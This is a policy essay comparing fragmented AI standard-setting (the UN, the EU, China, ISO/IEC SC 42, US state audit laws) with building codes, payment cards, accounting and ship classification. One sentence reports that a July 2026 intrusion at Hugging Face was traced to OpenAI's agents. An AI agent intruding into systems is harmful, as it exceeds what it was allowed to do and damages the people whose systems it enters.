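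China prefers the United Nations as the main forum. In July 2025 it also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, although Concordia AI's *Special Edition* found the details and timetable vague. The United States rejects a leading role for the UN. When the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel on AI in February 2026, Washington called the panel an overreach and said "AI governance is not a matter for the UN to dictate". The panel only writes reports, so an organisation with power over standards would presumably meet more resistance.

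The EU is less hostile to common standards, but it is also moving towards independence. The Commission's reform proposal of 6 October 2026 keeps alignment with international standards as the principle but explicitly allows departures. For sensitive products, Europe could decide case by case to let only organisations from the EU and like-minded countries take part in drafting, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Stéphane Séjourné, the Commission's vice-president for industry, said Europe must keep setting standards and not just follow those designed elsewhere. Member states and the Parliament still have to approve the plan.

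Junhua Zhu, writing for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs in 2024, warned that ISO and IEC could decline as nationalism eroded professionalism. So far, China and the West have both stayed in the two bodies' AI committee. Experts from China, the United States and several EU countries attended its April 2026 meeting, and Huawei reports on the committee's work to Chinese officials and companies. But they take part partly because the committee has no power over them. A lead body would have to decide which text prevails in a conflict, and China, the United States and the EU have not offered to accept such decisions.

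They might accept a lead body for test methods alone, because each would still be free to set its own limits. SC 42 is the most plausible candidate because all of them already take part in it. Singapore's proposal will show whether this can work. On ISO's usual schedules of 18 to 36 months, a standard proposed in April 2026 would appear between October 2027 and April 2029. The first Illinois audits, which could use such a method, become compulsory in January 2028.

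## What happened in other industries with rival standard-setters?

No organization has taken the lead on AI standards, and perhaps none will. Four older industries also had several private organizations writing standards on the same subject. All four ended up with binding rules, so they cannot show how often fragmentation prevents such rules. But they differ in who made the rules binding, how long it took, and whether the rival standards merged.

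### Building codes

In the United States, states and cities regulate most construction. Fire insurers published the first national model code, a text for governments to adopt, in 1905. Three associations of building officials later wrote their own. ICBO, mainly in the West, published its first code in 1927, SBCCI in the Southeast in 1945, and BOCA in the Northeast and Midwest in 1950. *Building Codes and Housing* (Listokin and Hattis, 2005) explains that most states and cities found technical codes too expensive to write and update themselves, so they enacted one of these texts, often with changes. Anyone could propose an amendment to a model code, but government officials voted on it.

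The three associations' building codes became law decades before the associations merged. By the early 1970s, almost 97 percent of cities with more than 10,000 people had a building code. The associations formed the International Code Council in December 1994 and published a full set of joint codes in 2000. By the end of 2004, 44 states used the main one.

Florida's building codes show that fragmentation can make people less safe even when every rule is binding. According to FEMA, the federal disaster agency, a 1974 law let each local government choose one of four codes, then amend and enforce it as it saw fit. In 1992 Hurricane Andrew wrecked thousands of buildings, and many insurers left the state. A study commission later found more than 400 local and state bodies applying the rules differently. The Florida Building Commission, which was created by the later reform, says that builders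 and inspectors could not cope with so many codes, and that the codes were not too weak. Florida passed a law in 1998 to create a single code, which replaced all the others in 2002.

Ten years of insurance payments suggest that the new code cut windstorm losses by up to 72 percent and saved about $6 for every dollar it added to building costs. In 2018 Hurricane Michael destroyed most of the older homes in Mexico Beach, while those built under the new code did fairly well. But the new code was also among the strictest in the country, so having one code instead of four can't explain all of the improvement.

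The merger of the three associations did not end the rivalry. In 2003 the National Fire Protection Association published a competing code, and FMLink (2003) reported that California chose it because the state fire marshal considered it safer. In March 2005 the state's building commission voted 8 to 2 to switch to the merged code (Walls & Ceilings, *California REJECTS NFPA 5000*, 2005). Meanwhile, California kept using a code based on a 1997 text. Its replacement did not take effect until January 2008, according to the California Building Standards Commission's *History of the California Building Code*. The governor had also suspended work on a new code, so the rivalry was probably not the only cause of the delay.

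Mobile home manufacturers wanted to sell the same home in many places, and a survey in the late 1960s found that varied local codes were their main obstacle. In 1976 a federal safety standard replaced the state and local ones. The moratorium on state AI laws that Congress considered in 2025 would also have preempted state rules, but without putting a federal safety rule in their place.

FEMA's *Building Codes Save* (2020) estimated that modern codes prevent $1.6 billion a year in damage from floods, hurricanes and earthquakes, or about $90 for each of the 18.1 million buildings in its model. The model left out the cost of building to the codes, and the National Association of Home Builders criticised this omission in *FEMA Study Shows Resilience Value of Building Codes but Understates Cost Impact* (2020). The more rigorous studies that Listokin and Hattis reviewed found that codes raised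 housing costs by 5 percent or less, but those studies were already old in 2005.

A single national text for building codes has not kept local law up to date. ASFPM's *2025 Building Code Adoption Tracking Fact Sheets Released* (2025) reports that only 21 percent of jurisdictions, with 38 percent of the population, had current codes for natural hazards. A jurisdiction's codes count as current only if it uses the 2021 or 2024 edition without weakening the relevant parts.

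### Payment cards

Visa announced a security programme for businesses that accept its cards in 1999 and put it into effect in 2001. Mastercard, American Express and Discover soon had programmes of their own. According to the payment processor Worldpay, many merchants struggled to comply with several at once. In 2004 Visa and Mastercard produced a common text, the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Its 12 basic requirements include running a firewall and changing default passwords. A council founded by the five largest card companies has owned the standard since September 2006, according to Visa's *Security Standards*.

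The standard became binding through contracts. A shop that wants to accept cards signs a contract with a bank, which has its own contract with the card company, and the requirements and fines pass down this chain. A shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards, and few shops can do without card payments. The industry went from the first working programme to a common standard in only three years, probably because a handful of companies owned the rival standards and could enforce the joint one.

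The five card companies shared a technical standard, but each kept its own rules on deadlines, proof of compliance and fines, according to InfoLawGroup's *The Legal Implications, Risks and Problems of the PCI Data Security Standard* (2008). A merchant that dealt with all five therefore had to satisfy five enforcement programmes.

State law followed in 2007, when Minnesota adopted part of the standard. Two years later Nevada required businesses that accept cards to follow all of it and gave them some protection from liability in return, according to InfoLawGroup's *Nevada Law Incorporates PCI and Provides a Liability Safe Harbor* (2009). Nevada's statute, as published on FindLaw, refers to the "current version" of the standard, so the card companies' council can change a legal duty in Nevada by revising the standard, much as NIST can change the terms of the Texas AI defence.

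Even with fines, compliance was slow. The Green Sheet, a trade magazine, reported that Visa expected 65 percent of the largest merchants to comply by the end of 2006, but only 35 percent were compliant in March 2007 and 40 percent in July. Passing an assessment did not guarantee security either. Thieves stole the details of about 40 million cards from the retailer Target in late 2013, only weeks after it had been assessed. In a 2012 article whose abstract Public Citizen posted, Edward Morse and Vasant Raval concluded that the private rules had worked well enough for people to trust cards but had not made the system completely secure. This seems fair, although nobody knows how much fraud there would have been without the standard.

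Scholars also disagree about who should write the rules. Levitin (2011), in *Private Disordering*, wanted regulators to ensure that everyone in the card networks had a say in security. *Cybersecurity in the Payment Card Industry* argues that political pressure would probably stop a government from doing better than the contracts. Levitin has a point, because the card companies wrote the standard and merchants had to pay to meet it.

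### Company accounts

Two private bodies dominate accounting standards. The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB) writes them for American companies, and the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) writes International Financial Reporting Standards (IFRS). The IASB cannot compel companies to use its standards, but in 2002 the EU passed a regulation requiring listed companies to use them for their group accounts from 2005. The European Commission must first endorse each standard, much as it reviews harmonised standards before citing them, and in 2004 it endorsed one on financial instruments without some of its parts. By 2013 the EU and more than 100 other countries required or allowed the international standards or a local variant, according to FASB (2020).

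Also in 2002, the two boards agreed to bring their standards closer together. They issued joint rules on some subjects, such as how to account for a takeover, but they extended deadlines and dropped some projects. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American listed companies, planned to decide in 2011 whether those companies should use the international standards. IAS Plus' *US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)* records that it postponed the decision. The SEC's *Work Plan for the Consideration of Incorporating International Financial Reporting Standards* (2012) called for more analysis. Cahill's *SEC Staff Publishes Final Report on Work Plan Regarding Incorporating IFRS* (2012) notes that the SEC's staff did not recommend whether, how or when to adopt the standards. American companies still use American standards.

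This mismatch, the same one as in the game with Arden and Belmont, produced two binding sets of rules. The United States had little reason to give way. According to IAS Plus' *SEC staff report on IFRS*, the SEC's staff found that the international standards were generally well regarded, but that Americans thought they had larger gaps in areas such as insurance and mining. The SEC made an easier compromise in 2007, when it let foreign companies listed in the United States file accounts under the international standards without reconciling them to the American ones.

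Evidence on the quality of company accounts suggests that enforcement matters more than the choice of standard. *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2013) examined how easily investors could trade shares, an indirect sign of whether they trust the accounts. Trading became easier mainly in five European countries that had tightened enforcement at about the same time as they switched to IFRS.

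### Ship classification

Shipping came closest to the race to the bottom that critics of fragmentation fear. Classification societies are private organisations that write technical rules for ships, inspect ships and issue certificates. Marine insurers rely on the certificates, and many governments authorise the societies to inspect ships that fly their flags. EMSA, the EU's maritime safety agency, counts more than 50 classification societies. The shipowner chooses the society and pays it, so an owner facing expensive repairs could look for a society that required fewer of them.

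The tanker *Erika* switched to a new classification society, RINA, in 1998. In December 1999 it broke in two off Brittany and spilled about 20,000 tonnes of oil. French courts later convicted RINA over the pollution. The case gave the public a specific society to blame, though the switch does not prove that RINA was more lenient than its predecessor.

Control tightened in several ways. The association that the leading classification societies had formed in 1968 later set rules for ships that change society. Since 1982, European port authorities have inspected foreign ships under a common system, and they can detain dangerous ones. The EU set common criteria for societies in 1994 and strengthened them in 2009. Under *Regulation (EC) No 391/2009* (2009), if a ship changes society for safety reasons, the new society can't issue official certificates until the flag state has had a chance to say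 whether the ship needs a full inspection. EU governments may authorise only recognised societies, and the European Maritime Safety Agency lists 11 of them.

Tighter control can also protect established societies from competition. The Commission's competition department investigated the association until October 2009, and the association updated some of its membership criteria. The Indian, Croatian and Polish societies joined within two years, according to Hansa's *Report on the international classification societies* (2011). AI developers who set common safety rules could face similar questions about whom the rules exclude.

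When the EU planned to make classification societies recognise each other's certificates, the marine insurers' international union warned that underwriters would reject a certificate without a guarantee that the society had done the work itself, as PortNews' *IMO and EU collide over Class certificate recognition* reports. The final regulation covers mutual recognition only for materials, equipment and components, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2009/391*. Governments could just as easily agree to recognise each other's AI tests and then find that customers or insurers don't trust them.

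Ships have become safer, but it's hard to know how much stricter control of the societies contributed. ITOPF, an industry body that helps clean up spills, counts about 25 large tanker spills a year in the 1970s and about 2 a year in the 2010s. Most of the fall came before the 2009 regulation, and double hulls and better navigation helped. Oversight was also uneven. According to Parltrack's summary of a Commission review, governments' monitoring reports varied widely in quality, and the Commission had no record of any port state notifying it of a negligent society, possibly because there were none or because few officials were looking.

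### What separated the cases?

| Industry | Rival rule-writers | What made the rules binding | Dates | Did the texts merge? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building | Three regional associations | State and local law | First codes 1927–1950; joint codes 2000 | Yes, but a competing code appeared in 2003 |
| Payment cards | Card companies | Contracts, then some state laws | Visa's programme 2001; joint standard 2004 | Technical text only |
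| Company accounts | FASB and IASB | EU regulation; US securities regulation | EU decision 2002, in force 2005 | Partly |
| Ships | More than 50 societies | Government authorisation, insurers and port inspections | Association 1968; EU laws 1994 and 2009 | No, but the EU set common criteria |

In every case except payment cards, it mattered that a public authority could enact a standard, and that authority did not have to wait for the rival standard-setters to agree. American states enacted regional building codes half a century before the code-writing bodies merged, and the EU adopted the international accounting standards while the United States kept its own. Rivalry did more damage when a single authority could not decide which standard to adopt, as in California after 2003.

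In the payment card industry, the power to refuse business made standards binding, as a law would have. Marine insurers had some of the same power over shipowners. Florida's insurers used theirs more bluntly by leaving the market, so bad construction in one county became a problem for homeowners across the state.

Disasters helped when people could tell what had gone wrong and who was responsible. Hurricane Andrew exposed bad building and poor inspection, and a classification society had certified the tanker *Erika*. Accounting had plenty of scandals, but it would have been hard to blame any of them on having two sets of standards, and the United States kept putting off its decision.

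The ease of switching best explains why shipping took so long. A shipowner could change the society that inspected a ship without changing the ship's route or customers. By contrast, a house can't move to a town with a weaker building code, and a shop can't accept Visa cards on another company's terms. Port inspections helped because they applied to every arriving ship, whichever society had certified it.

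With only four cases, these conditions are hard to separate from other explanations. The card companies may have moved quickly just because there were so few of them.

### What does AI have?

The EU, China and three American states have shown they are willing to regulate AI by passing binding rules, but they have few finished standards to write into law. Florida had four complete building codes in 1992, whereas in late 2026 the EU had cited one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. China has numerical limits, but most apply to the content of a model's answers, not to dangerous capabilities.

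Nobody has the power over AI developers that the card companies have over merchants. Customers may ask for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, but the certificate does not show how a model behaves, and some insurers would rather exclude AI than set conditions for covering it. Cloud providers could refuse computing power to a developer that skipped safety tests. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also build AI models or invest in companies that do, so they would be policing themselves and their partners. The card companies had a simpler incentive, since fraud hurt their business and merchants paid for much of the security. Governments are more promising enforcers because they buy a lot of software and can write safety requirements into the contracts, as the Pentagon does for cybersecurity.

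Some AI failures are now visible enough for people to assign blame. Investigators traced the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face to OpenAI's agents. Other harms are much harder to trace. A job applicant wrongly rejected by software may never learn that software was involved. If a model helps someone plan an attack, people can reasonably disagree about how much the help mattered.

A developer can't escape the AI Act while it sells in the EU, just as a builder can't escape the local building code. But under the Illinois law it can replace an auditor that is too strict, as a shipowner can replace a classification society. California will designate some auditors, much as the EU recognises classification societies, but no developer has to use them. The Illinois law could usefully be amended along the lines of the shipping rules, so that a developer that changes auditor has to give the new one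 the old one's findings and the state has a chance to ask for a full audit.

### Where does the comparison fail?

AI changes much faster than any of these industries did. The merged building codes come out every three years, and many governments adopt them years later. A sound roof design still works by then, but a test for AI models may be useless within months. If an AI rule took ten years, as Florida's code did after Hurricane Andrew, it would come too late for several generations of models.

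Referring to the current version of a standard, as Nevada does, would save time, but it requires trusting whoever updates the standard. The card companies lose business if their standard allows too much fraud, but AI developers might benefit from a weaker standard, at least until something goes badly wrong.

The older industries could also measure harm. Engineers can estimate the wind a roof must withstand, and insurers can add up the claims after a storm. Florida learned whether its building code worked because hurricanes hit many similar houses, both old and new. There is no such record for the most serious AI risks, and there are few agreed tests to use instead. Waiting for a disaster to supply the evidence would be dangerous, because the first one could be very large.

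Payment cards and accounting are the closer comparisons to AI. Card thieves change their methods in response to new defences, as people who misuse AI do. Accounting depends on judgement, and reasonable accountants can disagree about what a loan or a factory is worth. Regulators made accounting rules binding anyway, and after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a public board to inspect the auditors of listed companies. The nearest equivalent for AI is California's planned register of auditors.
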